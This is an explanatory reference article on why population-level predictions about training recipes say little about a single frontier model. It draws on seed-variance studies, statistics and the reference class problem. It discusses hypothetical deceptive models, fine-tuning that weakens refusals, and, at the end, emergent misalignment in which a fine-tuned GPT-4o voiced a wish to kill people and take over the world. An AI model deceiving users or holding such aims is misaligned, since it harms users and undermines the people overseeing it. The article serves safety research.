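# Why population-level predictions say little about a single frontier training run

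## What does it mean to call a frontier model a sample of one?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer tunes these weights on large amounts of text. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Some AI safety research tries to predict which traits training will produce in such a model. A trait here means a stable behavioural disposition, such as refusing harmful requests or deceiving users.

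Many of these predictions are about a way of training, not a particular model. A theorist might argue that a certain training objective produces deceptive models in one case out of five. Even if the theorist is right, the one model that a company has trained and released could be either deceptive or honest. Calling a frontier model a sample of one means that its developer has drawn once from the range of models the same training could have produced, and has built its products on that draw.

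### One model from raw text to release

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, documents the making of a single model, from collecting web pages to final safety testing. The model, also called MAI-Thinking-1, does not lead the field. Human raters slightly preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to it. It matches large open models such as Kimi-K2 in size and can serve as an example.

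Microsoft AI's engineers started with web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code. They removed duplicates and spam, tried to remove text written by other AI models, and mixed the rest so that code made up 54.6%. Software then split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Each update used 134 million tokens, and the main phase used 30 trillion, so there were roughly 224,000 updates. A further 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training", with a larger share of science and mathematics and much longer documents, completed the base model, MAI-Base-1. It has about a trillion weights and uses about 35 billion of them to process each token.

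A base model can continue almost any text, and post-training determines how it behaves towards a user. Microsoft AI relied mostly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Starting from MAI-Base-1, the company trained three specialists, one for mathematics and science, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. In the safety training, any answer that broke the company's policy received the lowest possible reward, however good it was otherwise, and needless refusals also lowered the reward. The engineers then fine-tuned a single model on text generated by the three specialists. A short final round of reinforcement learning, aimed at safety, over-refusal and style, produced MAI-Thinking-1. Along the way, red-teamers, people who try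 to provoke a model into harmful output, attacked successive versions.

During a run, the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume after a hardware failure, including the state of the random-number generators. A base model is the last checkpoint of its pretraining.

### Recipe, run and seed

A recipe is everything a developer specifies about training: data, architecture, objective, rewards and settings. The 54.6% share of code is part of MAI-Base-1's recipe, and the minimum reward for unsafe answers is part of its post-training recipe. A training run is one execution of training from start to finish and produces one particular model.

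The model that a recipe produces depends partly on chance. Microsoft AI started most of MAI-Base-1's weights at random values from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The order of the training text can also vary. Dropout, which switches off a random portion of each layer's output (15% in this case), added more randomness at every step. The recipe sets the kind and amount of randomness, while the actual values depend on the seed, a number that the developer feeds to the random-number generators.

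Microsoft AI made its pretraining deterministic, so two runs with the same hardware, software and configuration produce models that are identical in every bit. Repeating a run this way would therefore reveal nothing about variation. A second draw needs a different seed, or a change in hardware or software that alters how the chips round their sums. The first draw is still arbitrary, because engineers cannot know in advance which traits a seed will produce.

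Repeating "the same recipe with another seed" has a clear meaning for MAI-Base-1's main pretraining run, because Microsoft AI made no manual changes to the training configuration while it was under way. The meaning is less clear for post-training. The long reinforcement-learning run on science problems sometimes collapsed, and the engineers would then take a mid-trained checkpoint, fine-tune it on text from the failed run and continue from there. They used the same method to move their progress onto newer base models. A second team following the same written recipe would probably have had different collapses at different times. Claims about how often a recipe produces a trait are therefore better defined for pretraining than for the whole process of making a product.

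### A claim about many runs and a claim about one model

The population of runs is the set of all the models that a recipe could have produced. A population-level prediction is a claim about how a trait is distributed over that set. Write *M(R, s)* for the model that recipe *R* yields with seed *s*, where *s* stands for all the random choices together. The prediction "this objective yields trait T in a fifth of runs" then means:

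Pr over *s* [ *M(R, s)* has T ] = 0.2

The individual claim "this model has T" concerns *M(R, s\*)*, where *s\** is the one seed the developer happened to use. If training is deterministic, the recipe and seed determine whether this claim is true, even before anyone examines the model. The figure of 0.2 is the fraction of seeds that produce a model with T, not a measure of how deceptive a single model is or how often it deceives.

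Researchers can test the first claim by training many models and counting the outcomes, but to test the second they have to examine one model closely.

Researchers have trained small models several times from the same recipe, changing only the seed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used three pretraining seeds for each of 25 training corpora, for a total of 75 base models. For a frontier recipe, the population of possible models is almost wholly hypothetical because only one of them exists. Claims about that population are still meaningful, but they have to rest on theory or on experiments with smaller models.

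People also make the opposite mistake and infer a fact about the population from a single member. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues point out that jailbreak studies usually test one checkpoint and then attribute the list of prompts that break it to its pretraining data and safety training. Another run on the same data might have produced a different list.

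### Why developers stop at one

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models to measure how much benchmark scores vary with the random seed alone. Each model had 7 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens. A single run used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds each, or about 60 hours, which comes to some 15,300 chip-hours. All ten runs took about 153,000 chip-hours. Even at this small scale, the team described repeated runs as "expensive".

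Microsoft AI published enough figures to estimate the chip-hours used to train MAI-Base-1. The main pretraining run used 8,192 GB200 chips, a much faster generation. Overhead such as restarts and slowdowns took 51 hours, 10% of the total, so the run must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks, which is 4.2 million chip-hours. As a rough check, a rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, which gives 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 20% of peak speed that the company's chips sustained, this would take 3.5 million chip-hours, reasonably close to the first estimate. By the same rule, the run needed about 700 times the arithmetic of one of the 7B runs. These figures exclude mid-training and reinforcement learning.

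A second run would have tied up the whole cluster for another three weeks, which is a large commitment but not out of reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI development, found that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It counted only the runs that produced released models as final, not the trial runs that prepared for them. Final runs' share of the computation was somewhat larger than their share of spending, because they keep the chips busier than experiments do. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A company that spends most of such a budget on other things could repeat a final run.

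For an earlier generation, Microsoft AI did pay for a second large run, but used it to compare data mixtures rather than seeds. It trained two models with 23 billion active weights on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the proportions of the data sources. By the rule of thumb above, the pair took nearly nine-tenths of the arithmetic that MAI-Base-1's main run later took. The model trained on more science text did better at first on unseen science text, as small-scale tests had predicted, but the model trained on more code overtook it midway. The engineers suspect that two repetitive data sources in the science mixture were the cause. One run per mixture is not enough to separate the effect of the mixture from seed noise, though Madaan and colleagues found that continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to an answer, are less affected by that noise than accuracy is.

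The company's small models follow the same pattern. It trained several thousand of them on different data mixtures to decide which data to use.

Developers have little reason to repeat a frontier run with a new seed, because the result would probably be about as capable as the last model, whereas an experiment with a new data mixture or architecture may improve the next one. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies face many plausible research directions and have to spend heavily to find out which ones work. It also thinks OpenAI probably gave up some further training of GPT-5 because of market pressure. A developer under such pressure is unlikely to wait three weeks for a second version of a model it already has, especially since even a handful of extra runs would give only a rough estimate of how often a trait appears.

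### The argument in premises

The argument of this reference combines claims from separate literatures. In numbered form:

1. For each generation of models, a developer carries out one final pretraining run and obtains one base model. (Empirical)
2. The developer derives that generation's products from this base model. (Empirical)
3. Some traits that matter for safety differ between runs of the same recipe. (Empirical)
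4. A population-level prediction states in what share of runs a trait occurs, and does not pick out the runs that have it. (True by definition)
5. Conclusion: where that share is neither zero nor one, a population-level prediction can be true and still leave open whether the deployed model has the trait.

The first premise, that developers do one full training run for each frontier model, describes a practice that a developer with enough money could change. Microsoft AI reports one run behind MAI-Base-1, and Epoch AI counts one final run for each released model. Neither is a survey of the industry, and a company could train a second full model and discard it without telling anyone.

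The second premise matters because products of one base share a single draw of pretraining, so they may well all have the trait or all lack it. If a company instead sold ten products from ten separate pretraining runs, a prediction of one in five would at least suggest that about two of them had it. At Microsoft AI, the three specialists shared a base, MAI-Base-1, and so did the reward model that scored answers during the helpfulness and safety training. But the engineers carried text from earlier reinforcement-learning runs over to newer bases, so some of what the final product learned goes back to a different draw.

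The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chang and colleagues support it for refusals, finding that models pretrained from different seeds, with the same data and safety training, were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Madaan and colleagues support a weaker version for benchmark scores. But the models had at most 1 billion weights in the first study and 7 billion in the second, while MAI-Base-1 has 35 billion active weights. A trait such as deceptiveness is also neither a refusal nor a benchmark score. A critic can therefore accept the rest of the argument and still deny that the traits that matter vary at frontier scale.

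The proviso in the conclusion also excludes traits that a training recipe always or never produces. For example, every competent run on a mostly English corpus will produce a model that writes grammatical English, so the prediction about the population also holds for each individual model. Likewise, if a theory of training could show that some recipe always or never yields deceptive models, the argument would not apply to that prediction.

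## How much does a true claim about the distribution tell you about one run?

Suppose a research group trains several models from one recipe, changing only the seed, and measures how often each model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests. The average refusal rate is 70%. The group can learn the recipe's true average as precisely as it likes by training more models, but this will improve its forecast for the next model much less.

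### The mean and the next draw

Assume that refusal rates across seeds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean μ. Assume also that the group knows the standard deviation σ, which measures how far runs typically lie from the mean, to be 10 percentage points. The group has *n* independent runs, with an average refusal rate of X̄.

Two errors separate X̄ from the next run. X̄ misses μ by an error with variance σ²/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows because high and low runs partly cancel. The next run also misses μ, by an error with variance σ², and the earlier runs have no effect on that. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

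Var(X̄ − next run) = σ²/*n* + σ² = σ²(1 + 1/*n*)

A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run in 95% of cases, is therefore:

X̄ ± 1.96σ√(1 + 1/*n*)

The University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005), a set of lecture notes, contains the full proof. A formula sheet from the Norwegian university NTNU lists the same interval beside the 95% confidence interval for the mean, X̄ ± 1.96σ/√*n*. With σ = 10, the two behave very differently as the number of runs grows:

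| Runs studied | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ± 9.8 | ± 21.9 |
| 100 | ± 2.0 | ± 19.7 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.2 | ± 19.6 |

Going from 4 runs to 100 cuts the uncertainty about the mean by four-fifths, but cuts the uncertainty about the next run by only a tenth. The interval for the next run never gets narrower than ± 19.6 percentage points, however many runs the group adds. If 100 runs average 70%, the group can place the recipe's mean between 68% and 72%, but the next model could refuse anywhere from 50% to 90% of the requests.

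It is generous to assume that the group knows σ. If the group has to estimate σ from the same four runs and gets 10, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18 and the half-width to 35.6. The interval then extends past 100% because a bell curve only approximates the distribution of a percentage.

A cruder method uses the range of the earlier runs, without assuming a bell curve. If the runs differ only in their seeds, the next one is equally likely to take any rank among all *n* + 1, so it falls between the lowest and highest of the earlier runs with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). For the ten runs that Madaan and colleagues trained, this is 82%. Reaching 95% requires 39 earlier runs.

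*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments in which even experts confused these two kinds of uncertainty. Scientists traditionally emphasise how precise an estimate is more than how predictable individual outcomes are, and the experiments showed that this can seriously mislead people about what a result implies. Someone who reads that a recipe's average refusal rate is 70%, with an error bar of two points, could easily expect the next model to have a rate near 70%.

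### A trait that a model has or lacks

For a yes-or-no trait, no model can be close to the average. In the most favourable case, a theorist knows exactly what fraction *p* of a recipe's runs have the trait, and the developer learns *p* but has not examined its own model. Entropy, in bits, measures the developer's remaining uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes entropy as a measure of how uninformative a probability function is.

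The calculation starts from single outcomes. Learning that something with probability *q* has happened provides log₂(1/*q*) bits of information, so unlikely outcomes provide more. At *p* = 0.2, finding that the model has the trait provides 2.32 bits and finding that it lacks the trait provides 0.32. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. In general:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

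If a trait appears in a fraction *p* of training runs, the uncertainty about a single run that remains after learning *p* is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. It falls to 0.72 bits at 0.2, 0.47 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.01, and the values are symmetric around 0.5. A developer with no idea whether its model has the trait might consider both answers equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that *p* is 0.2 would remove only 0.28 bits, while learning that it is 0.01 would remove 0.92. The argument from a sample of one is therefore strong for traits of middling frequency and has almost no force when *p* is close to 0 or 1.

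Entropy, however, doesn't measure the stakes. At *p* = 0.01, a developer who assumes its model is honest will be right 99 times in 100, but might still consider a 1% chance of releasing a deceptive model far too high.

Someone who owns 1,000 independent runs of a recipe with *p* = 0.2 expects 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 models with the trait. The standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13, so the true number will lie between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time. The owner does not know which models have the trait but can budget for replacing about 200 of them, much as a life insurer can set premiums without knowing which customers will die. For the developer with one run, the same formulas give an expected count of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard deviation is therefore about 6% of the expected count for the owner and 200% for the developer. The owner's advantage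 depends on the runs being independent, and a thousand products built on one base model would not be.

The owner also benefits more than the developer from knowing *p* precisely. Suppose the theorist thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.39. The owner of 1,000 runs then has either about 10 models with the trait or about 390, and knowing which would be valuable. For the developer, the probability that its one model has the trait is ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.39 = 0.2, the same as if *p* were known to be 0.2. Further research would help the developer only if it moved this estimate to 0.01 or 0.39, not if it confirmed a suspected 0.2 to three decimal places.

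### When the average describes no run

Many traits vary by degree, and whether a developer's model will be near the average depends on the shape of the distribution. For example, a training recipe might produce two tight clusters of models. In a fifth of runs, the model deceives its users in about 90% of test conversations, and in the other four-fifths it does so in about 5%. The average deception rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%, but no model has a rate close to that.

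The interval from the bell curve also fails here. With a standard deviation of 34 points, the mean ± 1.96 standard deviations runs from −45% to 89%. This range includes impossible negative values and the entire gap between the clusters, but it ends just below the centre of the upper cluster, where the dangerous models are.

Two training recipes can have the same average deception rate of about 22% even if every model from one recipe deceives at about that rate, while most models from the other seldom deceive and the rest almost always do. A developer using the first recipe knows roughly how often its model deceives and could change the recipe if 22% is too high. A developer using the second probably has a model that seldom deceives but may have one that almost always does, and it is more urgent to find out which one it has than to change the recipe. The average alone doesn't distinguish these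 cases, so researchers have to report the whole distribution, or at least say whether it has more than one peak.

### Recipe, base model and post-training

So far σ has been a single number, but a finished model can differ from others for several reasons. The law of total variance divides the variation among them. Let *Y* be a model's score on some trait and *X* something a developer might know about the model. Writing E for an average and a vertical bar for "given", the law is:

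Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)]

The first term measures how far apart the group averages lie when models are grouped by *X*. The second is the average variance inside the groups, which remains after the developer learns *X*. Applying the law twice, first to the recipe *R* and then to the base model *B*, gives three terms:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *R*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *B*] | *R*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *B*)]

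- Var(E[*Y* | *R*]) comes from differences between the averages of different recipes.
- E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *B*] | *R*)] comes from differences between base models of the same recipe, each averaged over all the post-training runs that could follow.
- E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *B*)] comes from differences between post-training runs on the same base.

The post-training term covers only chance effects, including accidents such as reinforcement-learning collapses, so a deliberate change to a post-training reward counts under the recipe term.

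Suppose the total variance in refusal rates across a collection of models is 400, with 300 from recipes, 64 from base models and 36 from post-training. Someone who knows only that a model belongs to this collection faces a standard deviation of 20 and a 95% range of ± 39.2 points. A perfect theory of recipes would explain 75% of the variance but only halve the standard deviation to 10 and the range to ± 19.6 points, because the width of the range depends on the square root of the remaining variance. To cut the range to a tenth, a theory would have to explain 99% of the variance. Someone who had the perfect theory of recipes and also knew the average for this particular base model would be left with a standard deviation of 6, or a range of ± 11.8 points.

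For a yes-or-no trait, the variance within one recipe is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 when *p* is 0.2. Two recipes can have this same variance but differ in which stage of training it comes from. Under the first, a fifth of base models always lead to a deceptive product and the rest never do. All the variance lies between base models, so a developer with a bad base could repeat post-training with new seeds indefinitely without removing the trait. Under the second, every base model leads to a deceptive product in a fifth of post-training runs. All the variance lies in post-training, so repeating it once has a four-in-five chance of producing an honest model. The prediction "a fifth of finished models are deceptive" is true of both recipes, but a developer choosing between a new pretraining run and a cheaper repeat of post-training would also need to know how the variance divides between the two stages.

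The size of the recipe term also depends on which recipes are included, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice. If we compare a few slight variants of one company's recipe, their averages will probably be close together, and a theory of recipes will appear to explain little. The same theory may appear to explain nearly everything if we include the recipes for every language model that anyone has trained. The uncertainty about one model trained with a given recipe is the same in both cases.

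### One run in many populations

A similar choice arises in assigning a probability to a single case, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, cite work on it by John Venn in 1866 and later by Hans Reichenbach, and illustrate it with life insurance. An insurer cannot directly observe the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer instead finds the proportion of past customers of similar age, gender, weight and health who died within a year, and assigns that proportion to Alice. No past customer is identical to Alice in every respect, so the insurer has to choose which differences to ignore, and different choices can produce different death rates.

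The problem arises when an individual belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the trait has a different frequency in each. Roth and Tolbert take an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, who adapted it from L. Jonathan Cohen. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Ten of the 1,000 were former Boy Scouts, and 9 of them paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of them paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 if he counts as a spectator, 0.1 if he counts as a former scout and about 0.33 if he counts as a Canadian.

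Taken literally, these numbers do settle Alfred's case. Nine scouts and two Canadians add up to eleven, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups, and Alfred is the only candidate. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This does not help with Alfred, because the scouts and the Canadians are both narrow classes and neither contains the other.

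The same problem arises with a training run. MAI-Base-1 is one of the models that its exact recipe could have produced, but it also belongs to the models with about 35 billion active weights, the models trained mostly on code, and the models that Microsoft AI has trained. A trait might occur in 20% of the models from that recipe, 5% of the models of that size and 40% of the models trained mostly on code, and all three figures could be correct.

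The case is somewhat easier than Alfred's because one population stands out, namely the runs of the model's own recipe, which match it in everything the developer chose. But the reference class problem remains. People can disagree about whether the recipe includes unplanned steps, such as the engineers' responses to a collapsed run. More seriously, a theorist with only one run of a frontier recipe has to estimate *p* from other runs, and must choose whether to use small models, earlier generations or other companies' models.

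Narrowing the class further doesn't solve the problem. If training is deterministic, adding the seed, hardware and software to the description leaves a class that contains only one model. The trait's frequency in that class is either 0 or 1, and the only way to learn which is to examine the model.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Bayesians treat a probability as a credence, a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. They can accept everything above and still hold that *p* is the right starting credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three concepts of probability, as a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim, as a person's degree of confidence, and as a physical feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Once a model exists, it either has the trait or lacks it, and no physical chance remains. A developer can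 still have a credence about it, just as someone can be 50% confident that a coin that has landed under a cup shows heads.

There is a good argument for setting that credence equal to *p*. Suppose a developer states a credence *q* that its model has the trait and pays a penalty equal to the square of the error, (1 − *q*)² if the trait is there and *q*² if it is absent. Averaged over the recipe's runs, the penalty is:

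*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* equals *p*, so no other credence has a lower expected penalty. With *p* = 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.25 for a developer who defaults to 0.5 and 0.16 for one who says 0.2.

Such a credence can also settle what to do with a single model, so it is too strong to claim that *p* is uninformative about one run. Suppose that releasing a deceptive model would do ten times as much damage as withholding an honest one. Withholding then does less expected damage whenever the credence that the model is deceptive is above 1/11, or about 9%. A developer that knew only that *p* = 0.2 would have reason to withhold its model, and one that knew only that *p* = 0.01 would have reason to release it.

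But most of the argument holds even if the Bayesian reply is right. No choice of credence can reduce the remaining penalty of 0.16, which is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance within the recipe. A credence of 0.2 also describes the developer's information rather than the model. Two developers who drew different seeds from the recipe should both start at 0.2, even if one has a deceptive model and the other an honest one. Each should then revise that credence as soon as it has evidence about its own model, such as an audit result.

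The reply also leaves open which *p* to start from. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that this reference class problem also affects interpretations of probability other than the frequency one, including those that treat probability as a physical tendency or as a degree of belief (a credence). *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) points out that calling a probability a credence does not solve the problem, because a person still has to decide which objective facts should constrain the credence. Presumably all the relevant facts should, but Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which facts are relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

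Roth and Tolbert show that this difficulty shrinks for people who make many predictions. Suppose two statistical models both fit a hospital's records but often disagree about which patients will be readmitted. An analyst can take the patients to whom one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other and count how many return. The models predict different readmission rates for that group, so at least one must be wrong, and the analyst can correct it. Two equally well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing about a large share of patients, but this method cannot settle a disagreement about a single patient, because there is no average to check.

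A frontier developer has only one run with which to test a theory about the distribution. Suppose one theory of training implies that 10% of a recipe's runs produce deceptive models, and a rival theory implies 40%. With 100 independent runs, the first predicts about 10 deceptive models, give or take 3, and the second about 40, give or take 5, so the count would almost certainly show which theory was wrong. With one run, an honest model would favour the first theory by only 1.5 to 1 (0.9 to 0.6), and a deceptive model would favour the second by 4 to 1. To get even this weak evidence, the developer would first have to find out whether its model was deceptive, which is what it wanted the theories to predict.

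## How different are models trained on the same recipe?

The calculations above used invented spreads. Researchers measure real ones by training several models on the same recipe, changing only the seed, and comparing the results. Several early experiments used BERT, an older and much smaller language model from Google that learns by filling in hidden words. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 apply the method to modern chatbots and to traits that matter for safety, though with far fewer runs.

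### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small added layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

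The 100 models behaved very similarly on new examples of the kind they had trained on. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. In the training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first tends to follow from it, so a model can do well by answering "implied" whenever the words overlap. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object swap places like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. On pairs where a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates the subject from the verb, accuracy ranged from 4% to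 76%.

Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs, so even the best runs still partly relied on the shortcut. Results were more consistent on some other unfamiliar sentences. When the first sentence was in the passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") and the second reversed who did what, no model got more than 4% right. A forecast of near-total failure on passives would have been correct for all 100 models, but a forecast of 19% on swapped subjects and objects would have been far off for many.

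All 100 models shared one base, so the whole spread comes from fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining too might widen the spread further.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google did this a year later in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and called the pattern underspecification. A recipe is underspecified when it could return many different models that all have nearly the lowest achievable expected error on new data from the same source as the training data. Developers usually estimate this error by testing a model on held-out data, and by that test all of these models look equally good. This is harmless if the models also behave alike on other data, but if they don't, the developer ends up with an arbitrary one and has no warning from the test score.

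D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which produces defects that one run has and the next may lack, from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. As an example of structural failure, they cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks did help to predict the diagnosis, so any model that fitted the data well would have learned to use them. Two identically trained models should share such a defect, and someone who understands the data can predict it for a single run.

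To find out which kind of failure a recipe has, the team trained it with several seeds, confirmed that the models had similar held-out scores and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to expose a particular behaviour. The fault is probably structural if every model does equally badly, but if the results vary between models, the recipe is underspecified. The team found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language and the analysis of hospital records.

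For the language tests, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a 340-million-weight BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuned each base 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, the models rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The gap between the two ratings measures how strongly a model associates an occupation with women. The team then correlated these gaps with the actual share of women in each occupation in the United States. A correlation of 0 means that the model makes no use of the stereotype, and 1 means that it follows the statistics perfectly.

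The models' similarity ratings matched human ratings almost equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 0.960 and 0.965 while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with better task scores were not reliably more or less stereotyped (the rank correlations were only 0.21 and 0.08), so a developer who trained 100 models and released the most accurate one would have had little control over its bias.

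The design also makes it possible to split the variance between pretraining and fine-tuning, as in the formula for total variance above. D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic, which compares the differences between bases with the differences among fine-tunings of one base. With 20 fine-tunings per base, a standard estimate of the share of variance between bases is (F − 1)/(F + 19). For the gender correlations, F was 9.66 in the similarity task and 7.91 in the pronoun task, which gives shares of 30% and 26%. These figures are rough because there were only five bases, but they suggest that most of the variation in this trait arose in fine-tuning and that some bases consistently led to more stereotyped models than others.

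The five base models already differed before fine-tuning. On a benchmark that offers a model stereotyped, unstereotyped and nonsensical ways to complete a text, their scores were up to 3.35 points apart. The top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard spanned a smaller range, even though they differed in size, architecture and training data.

### Twenty-five pretraining seeds

Five bases are too few to show the shape of a distribution. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained a smaller BERT with 25 seeds. It then froze each base and trained five classifiers on top, also with different seeds, to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

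The classifier seeds explain some of this range, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to pretraining. Pretraining may matter more here than in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment because the base models were frozen, which limited what the later stage could change. The test also covers only 60 occupations, and the same models might rank differently on another 60.

Sellam and colleagues then tested a remedy by training each of the 25 bases a little longer on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a drop that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001), so the claim that swapping pronouns reduces gender bias is well supported for the population. But the treated models ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 and the untreated ones from 0.1 to 0.7, so some treated models were more biased than some untreated ones. Most bases improved, though it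 is unclear whether all of them did.

A laboratory with only one base could have applied the remedy, seen no improvement and wrongly concluded that it doesn't work. Sellam and colleagues published a statistical method to prevent such mistakes. It repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples to estimate how uncertain the average over seeds is. That uncertainty corresponds to the narrow interval for the mean in the earlier calculations, not to the wide one for the next run.

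### Refusals and cognitive biases after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune open chatbots, and this can weaken the chatbots' refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two general-purpose instruction datasets that contain no questions about safety, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from hate speech to financial crime, and used another language model to judge how many it fulfilled.

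Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four pairings, though the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same dataset, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Some of that nine-point gap is probably noise, because the models chose their words partly at random. If each of the 440 outcomes were an independent draw, five identical models would typically span four to five points. Fraser and colleagues also picked out this gap as their largest. So the evidence that the seed makes a large difference to the effect is modest, though the effect's direction is well established for these recipes. The content of the data mattered more, since harmfulness rose far less when the team replaced the human-written answers with answers Llama itself had generated.

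Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also found fairly small seed effects in a study of 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. They tested for it by asking a model what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. In half the cases, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than, say, 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

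The team fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each, and then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data. Changing the seed changed bias scores only a little, though slightly more than it changed factual knowledge scores. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

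This suggests that repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed will not remove a model's unwanted biases. But the study could not measure how much a new pretraining seed would change them, because the team had only one pretrained version each of OLMo and T5. The two models also have different architectures and training data, so the large difference between them combines the effect of their recipes with chance variation between the two pretraining runs. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several corpora but rejected it as too costly.

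### Emergent misalignment across seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave answers to unrelated questions that expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is closer to the traits in theories of deceptive AI than a gender correlation is, because it is a broad disposition that nobody put into the training data.

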